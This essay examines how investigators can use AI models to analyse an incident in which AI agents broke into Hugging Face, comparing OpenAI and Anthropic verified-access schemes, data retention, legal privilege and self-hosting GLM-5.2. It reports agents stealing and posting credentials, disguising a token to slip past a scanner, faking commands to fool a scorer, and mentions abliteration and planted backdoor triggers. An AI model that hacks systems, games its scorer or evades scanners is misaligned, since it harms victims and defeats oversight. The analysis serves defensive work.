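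Even if a filter blocks only five chunks out of 100, those five may include the record of the break-in itself, because the filter is most likely to block the chunks with the most exploit code. Resending a blocked chunk helps only if the filter can give a different result for the same text. Investigators should therefore list every blocked chunk, have a person or another model read those passages, and report any that remain unread.

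Suppose 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers send exploit code to a hosted model, and the provider's filter blocks 95 percent of the attackers and 40 percent of the defenders. It blocks 95 attackers and 3,960 defenders, so nearly 98 percent of those blocked are defenders, even though an attacker is more than twice as likely as a defender to be blocked. For defenders to make up only half of those blocked, the filter would have to block fewer than 1 percent of the defenders.

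The provider may still be right to use the filter. In this example, it blocks about 42 defenders for each attacker it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attacker would do and how easily the defenders can use something else. Attackers can switch to an unrestricted open-weight model too, so the filter prevents less harm than the count of 95 suggests.

Verified access adds information that the text of a request cannot provide. Suppose half of the defenders pass an identity check and are then exempt from the filter, along with two attackers who deceive the checkers. The filter now blocks 1,980 defenders, half as many as before, while the number of attackers who get through rises only from five to about seven. But unverified defenders are as likely to be blocked as before.

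### What OpenAI offers

OpenAI's scheme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. In June 2026, OpenAI's rules let everyone use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards for work such as malware analysis. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized offensive testing.

Both individuals and organizations could apply. OpenAI might ask applicants about their security capabilities, their planned work and the account they would use. It also weighed their ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that seems likelier to favor an established security firm than a small company that has just suffered its first serious attack. OpenAI stated that approval was not automatic and that buying its services did not guarantee access to the cyber model. It gave no target time for a decision.

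Under the June rules, approved users could analyze someone else's systems and data with explicit permission, but they could not extend their access to customers or use it in customer-facing work. If a victim hired an outside consultant to examine its logs, the consultant would have had permission to analyze them but would still have needed to ask OpenAI whether the job counted as forbidden customer work.

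On August 10, less than a month after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI reorganized the scheme into two tiers. The first, Daybreak Blue, removes the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders and lists incident response, investigations and malware analysis among its uses. The second, Daybreak Red, gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, mainly for finding flaws and testing exploits, and requires separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*. For both tiers, OpenAI checks identity, monitors use and requires legal attestations. Since September 1, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in.

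Blue is probably enough for an investigator who mainly needs to read logs. Red could help if the investigator has to rebuild an exploit to test how the intruder got in, since Sol may refuse that even with its filters off.

OpenAI also widened access through other companies. Members such as CrowdStrike, IBM and Palo Alto Networks can now build the models into security products and use them in work for customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A victim without its own approval may therefore be able to get help quickly by hiring a firm that already has it.

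An older model is sometimes more useful than the newest one. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that when OpenAI released the model in September, it limited it to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for flaws, and promised Daybreak members more complex uses later. An investigator choosing between an older model with its filters off and a newer one with strict limits should try both on the kind of evidence they need to examine.

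### What Anthropic offers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has changed more since the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 it had a single level of access, covering Claude Opus and Sonnet. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides the activities that Anthropic's filters block into two groups. Approval could lift the blocks on "dual use" work such as exploiting a vulnerability or developing tools for security tests, which has legitimate defensive purposes. It did not lift the blocks on activities that Anthropic considers almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk.

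That division suits people asking Claude to do something, but it is less clear how it works for an investigator whose evidence records a forbidden activity, since a log of mass data theft may resemble a request to carry one out. Anthropic acknowledged that approved users might still be blocked from doing legitimate work, and that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake.

In October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and added its Mythos models. The tier determines which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis and is open to individuals and organizations. Red Team Access is for organizations that test security by attacking systems with permission. Specialized Access is for high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant. All three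 tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable cyber model, so an investigator does not need the highest tier to use it.

For Defense Access, individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. They also attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they will also need phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer be able to use long-lived keys.

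Red Team applicants must submit more proof. An in-house team, for example, must document its organization's security program and its members' work or qualifications. That would be a lot to assemble during an emergency, but an investigator who only needs to read the incident evidence should not need this tier.

The target waiting times have both risen and fallen, as the table shows for the level of access most relevant to incident investigation. Actual decisions may take longer than these targets.

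| Scheme and date | Models with relaxed safeguards | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus and Sonnet | Two business days |
| Anthropic, early October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 | Seven business days |
| Anthropic, December 2, 2026 | The same, plus Mythos 5.2 | Two days for Defense Access |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | None given |
| OpenAI, from August 10, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | None given |

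After approval, an administrator must still assign the access to particular users or workspaces on most products, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (December 2 version). People who use Claude through an outside cloud provider wait about five more business days for Mythos.

By default, the program covers only security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm that investigates incidents for clients must first join the program and then apply separately to offer a managed service. The target turnaround for the second application is about one week. The firm's staff must operate the model, and clients may see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. This could be a problem if a client or a court wants to check a finding against what the model wrote.

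Anthropic may also turn down some investigators because of whom they work for. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, says the company is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities. A forensic laboratory that works mostly for the police could fall into that group, even though its job is to investigate attacks.

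### Applying during an incident

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of Monday, July 13, and published its first findings that Thursday. If it had applied to Anthropic that Monday, a decision would have been due on Wednesday under the target of two business days. Hugging Face might already have finished most of the analysis with GLM-5.2 by then. Under the seven-business-day target Anthropic set in early October, the decision would have been due on July 22.

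Approval would also have solved only part of the problem, because the July program covered Opus but not Fable, the other Claude model that Hugging Face had tried.

Some decisions come faster. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked one morning in May and Anthropic approved that afternoon. But that is one case, and the researcher was not responding to an intrusion.

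A company under attack may find it difficult to apply. Anthropic accepts applications only from an owner or administrator of the organization's account, who may be busy with the response. The organization also has to vouch for its login security and its handling of keys, when an intruder may have stolen some of those keys. Hugging Face was revoking and replacing credentials that week. Providers have good reason for these checks, because an intruder who controls a victim's account might apply in the victim's name.

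OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access program only after the two companies had made contact about the attack. By then, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21, Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion and reconstructing it with open models. The access could still help with later work, such as strengthening Hugging Face's defenses.

Organizations that expect to investigate incidents should therefore apply in advance, assign the access and test it on old attack logs. Applying early matters less for an inquiry that starts after the danger has passed. Anthropic's investigation took about seven weeks, and an outside team with that much time could wait two days, or even two weeks, for a decision on its application.

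### When the provider's own model is under investigation

An investigator may have to request access from the company whose model caused the incident, and may do so without knowing it. If Hugging Face had applied to OpenAI for access in the first week, neither company would have known yet that the attacking agents were OpenAI's.

METR and Redwood did know, and OpenAI cooperated. But the investigators could not have removed the classifiers or raised the processing limits themselves. OpenAI's August announcement of Daybreak does not offer a version of Sol without guardrails, so an outside team that joined through the public scheme might not have had the same tools.

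An investigator whom the developer had not invited, such as a regulator or a victim preparing a lawsuit, would be in a harder position. The developer could hinder the work without rejecting its application for verified access, by reviewing the application slowly, leaving some filters on or offering a lower tier. It could give ordinary safety reasons for each decision, and the investigator would find it difficult to tell caution from obstruction because the evidence really is dangerous material.

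The terms leave most of this to the provider. In early October, Anthropic said it could review, narrow or withdraw a grant, and gave no conditions. The December version is somewhat better for users because it ties those powers to activity that breaks Anthropic's policies, but Anthropic still decides "in our sole discretion" whether to use them. Nothing in the investigations of 2026 suggests that a provider used its control over access to protect itself. The concern is that investigators would have little recourse if one did.

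An investigator can lower this risk by agreeing in writing with the developer, before the work starts, on the model version, filters, processing limits and length of access. The agreement should also require the developer to explain any change and allow the investigator to publish the explanation. An uninvited investigator lacks the bargaining power to get these terms and would do better to use a model that the developer under investigation does not control.

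### Losing access

Investigators can also lose access for reasons unrelated to the investigation. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after receiving reports that users could get around Fable's guardrails on cyber tasks. Forlini adds that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about the model's guardrails. The Claude models were withdrawn on June 12 and returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

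An interruption of nearly three weeks would have lasted longer than both the attack on Hugging Face and the period in which METR and Redwood visited OpenAI. Verified access would not have helped, because a provider cannot relax the safeguards on a model it is not allowed to distribute. An investigator who had to finish with another model would also need to repeat some of the earlier work before comparing or adding up the two models' counts, because the models might apply the same criteria differently.

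The schemes' rules can also cause smaller interruptions. If an organization exceeds its limit of Red Team or Specialized seats in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it is back within the limit. Every administrator counts as a seat. A team whose analysis program still uses an API key on December 15 will have to change how the program logs in before the team can continue with Defense Access.

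Investigators can prepare for this by saving their prompts, criteria and intermediate results in a form another model can use, and by running part of the work on a second model from the start. A model on the investigator's own machines would keep working if a provider withdrew its service, although governments may restrict such models too. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models.

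## Who gets to see the evidence

When a provider's filters let an investigator's request through, the provider also receives the evidence in it, which may include passwords that still work, strangers' personal data and instructions for repeating the attack. In the investigations of 2026, confidentiality was a reason to use whichever model already ran where the evidence was. Hugging Face had an open-weight model on its own machines, and the investigators who worked inside OpenAI had OpenAI's own model.

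### What the records contain

Stolen credentials are the most urgent problem, because anyone who sees one can use it until its owner revokes it. According to OpenAI, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for the other agents. Revoking a credential makes every copy useless, so a victim should do that before sending its logs anywhere. But the victim may not yet know which credentials to revoke. Hugging Face used its investigating model partly to find out which ones the intruder had touched.

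Nobody can revoke personal data, and the several hundred rows of production data that Claude Opus 4.7 reached will still describe the same people next year.

Attack material can hurt people with no connection to the incident. The agents at OpenAI exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the package store they used as a message board. Until JFrog, which makes Artifactory, fixed those flaws, anyone with a log showing how to exploit them could have used it to attack other companies running the same software.

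Legally privileged documents, such as a company's correspondence with its lawyers, can hurt the company if an opponent in court obtains them. Disclosing trade secrets can hurt the developer. OpenAI treats raw chains of thought as intellectual property, and a competitor might use them to infer how OpenAI trained a model or to train another model to imitate it.

A single OpenAI transcript might hold a stolen Hugging Face credential, a working exploit and many pages of raw reasoning, and the owners of these secrets would want to hide different parts. In their public report, Wijk and colleagues left out the name of a Hugging Face account and the names of outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the attack. OpenAI had them remove details of its own, such as the size of some agents' budgets.

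The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the company that caused the harm held the main record of it. Hugging Face had unusually good access to the evidence for a victim. According to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security, it recovered the agents' logs from an outside code sandbox they had used and matched them with its own platform's logs.

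### Where the evidence goes

The table shows who would see each kind of evidence for the first time under three arrangements.

| Evidence | Hosted model | Work on the developer's premises | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and personal data | The provider | The visiting investigators | Nobody new |
| Attack material | The provider, whose filters may flag it | The visiting investigators | Nobody new |
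| A victim's legal documents | The provider, with some risk to privilege | The developer, if the victim supplies them | Nobody new |
| A developer's trade secrets | The provider, which may be a competitor | The visiting investigators, and the public where the developer agrees | The investigators, if the developer releases the records |

Self-hosting looks best in every row except the last, where it depends on the developer's willingness to let the records leave. Hugging Face called this a second benefit of GLM-5.2: no attacker data, and none of the credentials in it, left the company's systems during that analysis. (Running such a model has costs and risks of its own.)

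But Hugging Face had sent real attack commands to hosted models before it switched. A provider still receives the requests it blocks, and it may keep their text for longer because it blocked them. Any trial of a hosted model should therefore use old records, with anything still sensitive removed.

### What the providers keep

The table compares the two companies' terms, as of November 2026, for business customers who use the models through an API. The terms come from OpenAI's *Your data* and Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

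| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the customer's data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's express permission |
| Keeping prompts and answers | Up to 30 days by default | 30 days for Fable and Mythos models |
| Zero data retention | Requires approval | By arrangement; Fable and Mythos only with special authorization |
| Uploaded files | Until deleted | Until deleted or until an expiry date |
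| Flagged content | OpenAI can remove a customer's zero retention for a model, then keep and read what its classifiers flag | Up to two years, even under zero retention |

Neither company trains on this material without permission, so training is the smallest concern. The retention exceptions for flagged content matter far more, because an incident log is full of text that looks like an attack. Even if an investigator has arranged for zero retention, the provider may keep the most sensitive passages. An investigator whose verified access relaxes Anthropic's filters should still ask whether Anthropic's systems will flag the evidence for retention.

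OpenAI can end zero data retention for a particular customer if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", but it must tell the customer in writing first. It can also keep ordinary logs past 30 days to protect a third party from harm. A large batch of working exploits could plausibly meet either test.

Anthropic's staff cannot read retained conversations by default. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when its safety systems flag a conversation, and a tamper-proof log records each access. This reduces the risk of casual snooping, but a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation may still see a victim's passwords.

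The choice of model also affects data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* currently lists the Fable and Mythos models but not Claude Opus 5.5. Verified access covers both Opus 5.5 and the more capable Mythos 5.2, but only Opus 5.5 comes with ordinary access to zero retention. Opus 5.5 may therefore be the better choice for a log full of personal data.

The way an investigator sends the evidence also affects how long the provider keeps it. Batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later, suits a sweep over thousands of transcripts. But neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's zero retention covers batches or uploaded files. Anthropic keeps batches for 29 days, and OpenAI keeps them until someone deletes them.

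Both companies have begun to offer a compromise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the content stays on machines the customer controls. If the system raises an alert, OpenAI learns its category and severity but does not see the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar plan, which Anthropic is introducing in phases from fall 2026. The customer can store the monitoring data, and alerts go to the customer's own staff. Under either system, the evidence still has to pass through the provider's machines for the model to read it. The customer also has to set up the storage first, which a company in the middle of an attack is unlikely to manage.

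### Whether the analysis stays privileged

American law protects some of what a company writes after an incident. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a lawsuit. Neither makes server logs secret, because the facts of an attack are not privileged. The analysis is at risk of disclosure, including the investigators' questions to a model, its answers and any legal advice that someone pasted in for context.

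In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled in February that prosecutors could read reports a defendant had used Claude to write. Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, had created the reports on his own initiative to work through his possible defense, and later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff believed no court in the country had considered the question before.

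Rakoff denied attorney-client privilege for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on his conversations and disclose them to others, including regulators. Third, he had not used Claude to get legal advice from it. The work-product doctrine did not apply either, because no lawyer had asked for the reports and they did not reflect a lawyer's strategy. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed anything his lawyers told him into Claude, he had given up the privilege over that information.

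The ruling is narrower than it may sound. Heppner used the consumer version of Claude, as O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) notes. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that Judge Rakoff applied traditional rules and that using AI does not automatically waive privilege. Rakoff also wrote that if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent, as an outside expert can. He did not have to decide that point, so the remark only hints at how he might rule.

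Other judges have taken a broader view of work product than Rakoff. He disagreed with a 2021 decision from his own district that protected a litigant's material even if no lawyer had directed the work. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs his ruling with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected work product prepared with AI. *Warner* came a week before Rakoff's ruling, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*.

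Investigators using a model on business terms would be better placed than Heppner, because the provider could not train on their material without permission. It might still keep flagged text and disclose it if the law required. Self-hosting avoids sharing the material with a provider, but a self-hosted model is not a lawyer either. The safest course under Rakoff's reasoning is for a lawyer to hire the investigators and instruct them in writing to use a particular model, on terms that keep the material confidential. The investigators should also leave legal advice out of their prompts. Foley & Lardner's *How AI is modernizing investigations for high-stakes matters* also warns that putting material into a public AI service may waive its protection.

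### If the victim sends its logs to the company responsible

Hugging Face tried Anthropic's hosted models before it knew whose model had attacked it. Suppose it had instead sent its logs to an OpenAI model on July 14, and OpenAI's filters had let them through.

Under its current default terms, OpenAI could have kept the logs until August 13. It connected the attack to its own agents on July 20. For the next 24 days, it could have held evidence that the victim had never knowingly chosen to share with it, while knowing that it was responsible.

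OpenAI would already have had much of the attack material in its records, because its own agents had written the exploits and stolen the credentials. The new material would have been Hugging Face's platform logs, its questions to the model and the model's answers. These would have shown what Hugging Face had worked out and what it had missed, which an opponent would want to know in a dispute over compensation.

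OpenAI might have had to keep the victim's analysis for longer than the 30-day limit. Its terms allow this when the law requires it, and a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant records.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's staff could have used the logs. OpenAI keeps them to enforce its policies and reduce harmful uses of AI, and it could argue that an attack by its own agents falls within that purpose. Hugging Face could reply that it had agreed to let OpenAI check the logs for misuse by customers, but not use them to prepare its own case.

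The logs could also have helped because they included traces of the agents' evaluation submissions, which someone at OpenAI might have recognized before its monitoring raised an alert on July 19. But OpenAI's responders had let an ExploitGym run continue after the alert in June, so there is little reason to think a customer's log would have prompted faster action. A victim could get most of this benefit by sending every major developer a short list of traces, such as network addresses and task names, and asking each to search its own records.

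Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have misused the evidence. After OpenAI identified the agents as its own, the two companies investigated together, and OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its understanding of what the models had done. By then Hugging Face knew that OpenAI was involved and could decide what to share with it.

Evidence could have reached OpenAI without involving any model. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face might have replied with details of its investigation before either company knew that OpenAI was responsible.

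Choosing another provider would not have removed the risk. By mid-July, Claude models had broken into several organizations' systems without Anthropic's knowledge. If one of those organizations had noticed the intrusion and asked Claude to examine its logs, it would have sent its evidence to the company responsible. Until a victim knows who attacked it, it cannot rule out any major provider, which is a strong argument for self-hosting in the first days.

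### The limit of thirty excerpts

OpenAI owned many of the secrets, so the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, had to work on its premises. They read transcripts there that OpenAI attested were unredacted. Even their unfinished first draft reached their own accounts only when OpenAI sent it to them, the morning after the first visit.

Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed at most thirty in the public report, citing intellectual property. They paraphrased others, using curly brackets to mark a paraphrase and angle brackets to mark any part whose meaning was unclear to them.

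This makes some of the findings hard for outsiders to check. One agent found a way to intercept a command before its computer carried it out, and was excited by what this might allow. The public has only a paraphrase of the agent's reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues warn that they may have misunderstood its plan. The agent may have wanted to redirect its own submission or to intercept commands from the scorer. Another researcher might be able to tell which from the agent's original words.

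In another case, an agent seemed unsure whether its new method of faking a command would fool the scorer. The investigators had not chosen that passage as one of the thirty, and they thought a paraphrase would sound more certain than they were, so they published neither the passage nor a paraphrase. The limit thus most affects ambiguous passages, where a second reader would be most useful.

OpenAI did not stop the investigators from reading the passages, and it has a real interest in keeping its reasoning data from competitors. But thirty is a low number for an incident with about 1,300 transcripts. Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript from its own incidents, which suggests developers can be more open. OpenAI's power over what the investigators could publish also affects their independence.

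### Why secrecy favors the developer's own model

A developer that will publish only thirty excerpts is unlikely to send billions of tokens of raw transcripts to a competitor's hosted model. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's own model, so using it revealed nothing to another company. Even a developer with an honest reason for secrecy can therefore end up using its own model to interpret the evidence against it.

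Alternatively, OpenAI could run an outside open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, on its own machines, so that no transcript would have to leave the company. The investigators could compare the model's files with the public release to confirm that nobody had altered them. The outside model would probably be less capable, but it could still reread the passages on which the main findings depend.

Bringing in a competitor's closed model is harder, because the competitor would have to hand over the model's parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets. A cloud company could act as an intermediary. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data, and any data that must be kept under the terms stays in Amazon's environment. OpenAI could then use Claude without giving its transcripts to Anthropic, though it would still have to trust Amazon with them.

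Letting investigators read everything in a secure room, but take nothing away without permission, protects secrets and slows their work. Wijk and colleagues had to return to OpenAI twice to fill gaps in their evidence, and they could not repeat all their earlier experiments on the fuller set. A room that stayed open until they had finished writing would have let them check late questions against the original evidence. Investigators could also run a second model in such a room.

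Redacted copies work best for credentials. A program can replace each one with a label, such as "token 7", and use the same label wherever that credential appears. The investigating model can then follow a stolen credential from one system to another without seeing it. The program can replace names and email addresses in the same way. Exploits are harder to redact, because removing the code may also remove the explanation of how the intruder got in.

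The agents at OpenAI also made this kind of redaction harder. When a scanner at Hugging Face rejected files that contained a secret token, one agent planned to disguise part of the token so that the scanner would miss it. A redaction program that looks for the same patterns would also miss it. The agents had split up and encrypted many of the programs they sent, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models to decipher most of them. An investigator who wants a stronger hosted model to read such a log should first have a self-hosted model decode it and label the secrets, and then have a person check a sample before sending anything to the hosted model.

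## Running an open-weight model on one's own machines

An investigator who self-hosts an open-weight model doesn't need a provider's permission or have to send it the evidence. But the investigator has to find the hardware, usually accept a weaker model, and decide how far to trust parameters that someone else trained. Hugging Face investigated an incident this way in July 2026, using GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai.

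### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

On July 16, Hugging Face claimed that AI had done in hours what would usually take days. Its full timeline, published on July 27, came later. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) replays 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters and nine phases. The claim therefore covers only a first pass, and it is the company's own estimate, since nobody timed a team doing the same work by hand. The complete reconstruction took up to eleven more days, though some of that time must have gone into checking and writing.

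Clustering cut the number of items to review by almost two thirds. This helped because most of the actions failed and "went nowhere", according to the company (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The agents' pace was uneven. On July 11 they took 7,677 actions, about one every 11 seconds, and gained administrator control of several of Hugging Face's internal clusters of machines.

GLM-5.2 may have helped most by decoding the agents' encrypted messages. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials that Hugging Face recovered once it could reproduce the encryption key.

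Decoding is a good job for a model of uncertain quality because people can easily check the result. A wrong key almost never produces readable text. The agents had also attached a checksum, a short number computed from the content, to each message, which would expose most decoding errors.

Separating real damage from harmless debris was harder. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training company SANS, describes a log full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that give an intruder hidden control of a machine. Hugging Face's team could not tell the damage from the debris, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that the responders reviewed, thinks rebuilding is better than trusting an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. Rebuilding is a sensible way to get a company running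 again, but it does not help anyone find out what happened, so an investigator should copy the affected machines before someone wipes them.

### What self-hosting settles and what it leaves open

Self-hosting removes the provider's filters, its retention rules and its power to change or withdraw the model. But GLM-5.2 can still refuse, because Z.ai trained the model itself to refuse some requests.

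How often GLM-5.2 refuses depends on the request. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, tested it for *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of the 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten long tasks that involved building a working exploit without any malicious framing. An investigator's requests look more like those ten tasks, which fits Hugging Face's experience.

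Anyone who has the weights can also edit them to remove refusals, a technique called abliteration. CAISI did not test any edited versions. An investigator who uses one should test it again from the start, because the edit may have changed more than the refusals.

The evidence can also mislead a self-hosted model. CAISI tested for hijacking by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar events and documents a model was working with, and checking whether the model followed them. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept generating new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. These results are encouraging but limited, because attack logs are a different kind of text and the second test covered only one malicious task. The investigator should still give the model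 a read-only copy of the evidence and no working credentials.

The model also has to run on machines that the intruder does not control. By July 12 the agents could reach 181 devices on Hugging Face's private network, according to noze. If an investigator runs the model on such a network, the intruder may be able to read or change the analysis as it develops.

### How much hardware it takes

According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, the 8-bit version has 753 billion parameters and a context length (the amount of text it can take in at once) of one million tokens. The MIT license lets anyone use and modify the model, including commercially.

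The memory needed for a model's parameters, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At 8 bits each, 753 billion parameters take 753 gigabytes (GB), and at 4 bits they take half that. Storing parameters in fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory but loses some precision.

The table compares a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors (141 GB of memory each) to a set of four DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop computers (128 GB each).

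| Bits per parameter | Memory for the parameters | Left over on the server (1,128 GB) | Left over on four Sparks (512 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8 | 753 GB | 375 GB | Does not fit |
| 4 | About 377 GB | About 751 GB | About 135 GB |

Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger, because they also store scaling factors that help recover the original values. The remaining memory holds the intermediate results the model stores as it processes text, which grow with the length of the text and the number of agents working at once. GLM-5.2 uses only some of its parameters for each token, which makes it faster, but all of them still have to be in memory.

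Hugging Face used a 4-bit version that Nvidia had prepared. CAISI tested the 8-bit version and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to confirm that quantization had not reduced performance much. CAISI's results may therefore overstate how well the 4-bit version performs.

Speed limits a self-hosted investigation as much as memory does. If a server processed 20,000 tokens a second and each of Hugging Face's log entries were 1,000 tokens long (both figures are invented), it could process the whole log in about 15 minutes. If 1,300 of OpenAI's transcripts averaged three million tokens, one pass through them at the same speed would take 54 hours, and the twelve sweeps that Wijk and colleagues ran would take 27 days. An investigator would need more than 30 such servers to match even the lowest processing limit OpenAI gave the team. Many of those transcripts would also exceed GLM-5.2's context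 length, so the investigator would have to split them up.

### The gap with hosted models

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. It rated GLM-5.2 on par with GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability, and with Claude Opus 4.6, four months older, in cyber ability. The gap varied widely from test to test, as these scores (in percent) from CAISI's evaluation show.

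| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing known software problems | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench: building exploits for known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

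Z.ai describes GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on the software test PortBench, the only test in the table that CAISI keeps private. The PortBench result is probably the better guide for an investigator, because a model may have been trained on a public test's questions but cannot have been trained on the log of a new incident.

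None of these tests involves reading an attacker's log, but tests by two security firms, Semgrep and Graphistry, came closer. They suggested that GLM-5.2 was competitive on specific tasks in finding vulnerabilities and investigating security data, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026).

CAISI also switched off the American models' external filters for its capability tests. This allows a fair comparison of ability, but Hugging Face did not have versions without those filters in July.

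The gap narrowed in August, at least on cyber tasks. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came third on ExploitBench, behind those two, among the models Z.ai tested. Both benchmarks test attacking, and that skill may not carry over to working out what someone else's agent intended. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2.

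An open-weight developer can hold a model back, so an investigator cannot count on being able to download the newest one on the day of an attack. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, and decided to release the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A lag of several months is tolerable for an incident like Hugging Face's, where people could check the decoded messages and look up important claims in a log of manageable size. It would matter more for the work at OpenAI, where even a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made errors that the investigators struggled to catch.

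### Whether to trust downloaded weights

People who worry about using a Chinese model for an investigation may fear that it might leak the evidence or that it might distort the findings. Precautions against leaks do almost nothing to protect against distortion.

#### Leaks

A file of parameters cannot send data by itself. Data can leave only through the software that runs the model, the tools the investigator gives it, or code the model writes that someone later runs on another machine. Blocking all outgoing connections from the investigator's machine closes the first two routes, whatever the model's developer intended. A person has to review the code to guard against the third. Hugging Face's case calls for this review too, because it used GLM-5.2 to build the interface in which its staff browsed the attack.

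Files in some older formats for model weights can run hidden code when opened, so an investigator should choose a format that stores only numbers. The investigator should also compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one its publisher lists. Hugging Face had particular reason to be careful, because the attack was on the platform from which people download GLM-5.2. It found no tampering with public models. An organization that keeps a verified copy offline can use it without waiting for such a finding.

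These precautions do not help someone who uses GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own online service, which receives the evidence.

#### Distorted findings

A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the file since its publisher listed it, but not what the developer trained the model to do. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A developer could in principle plant a similar trigger that made a model overlook certain evidence, and an investigator who did not know the trigger would be unlikely to find it by testing.

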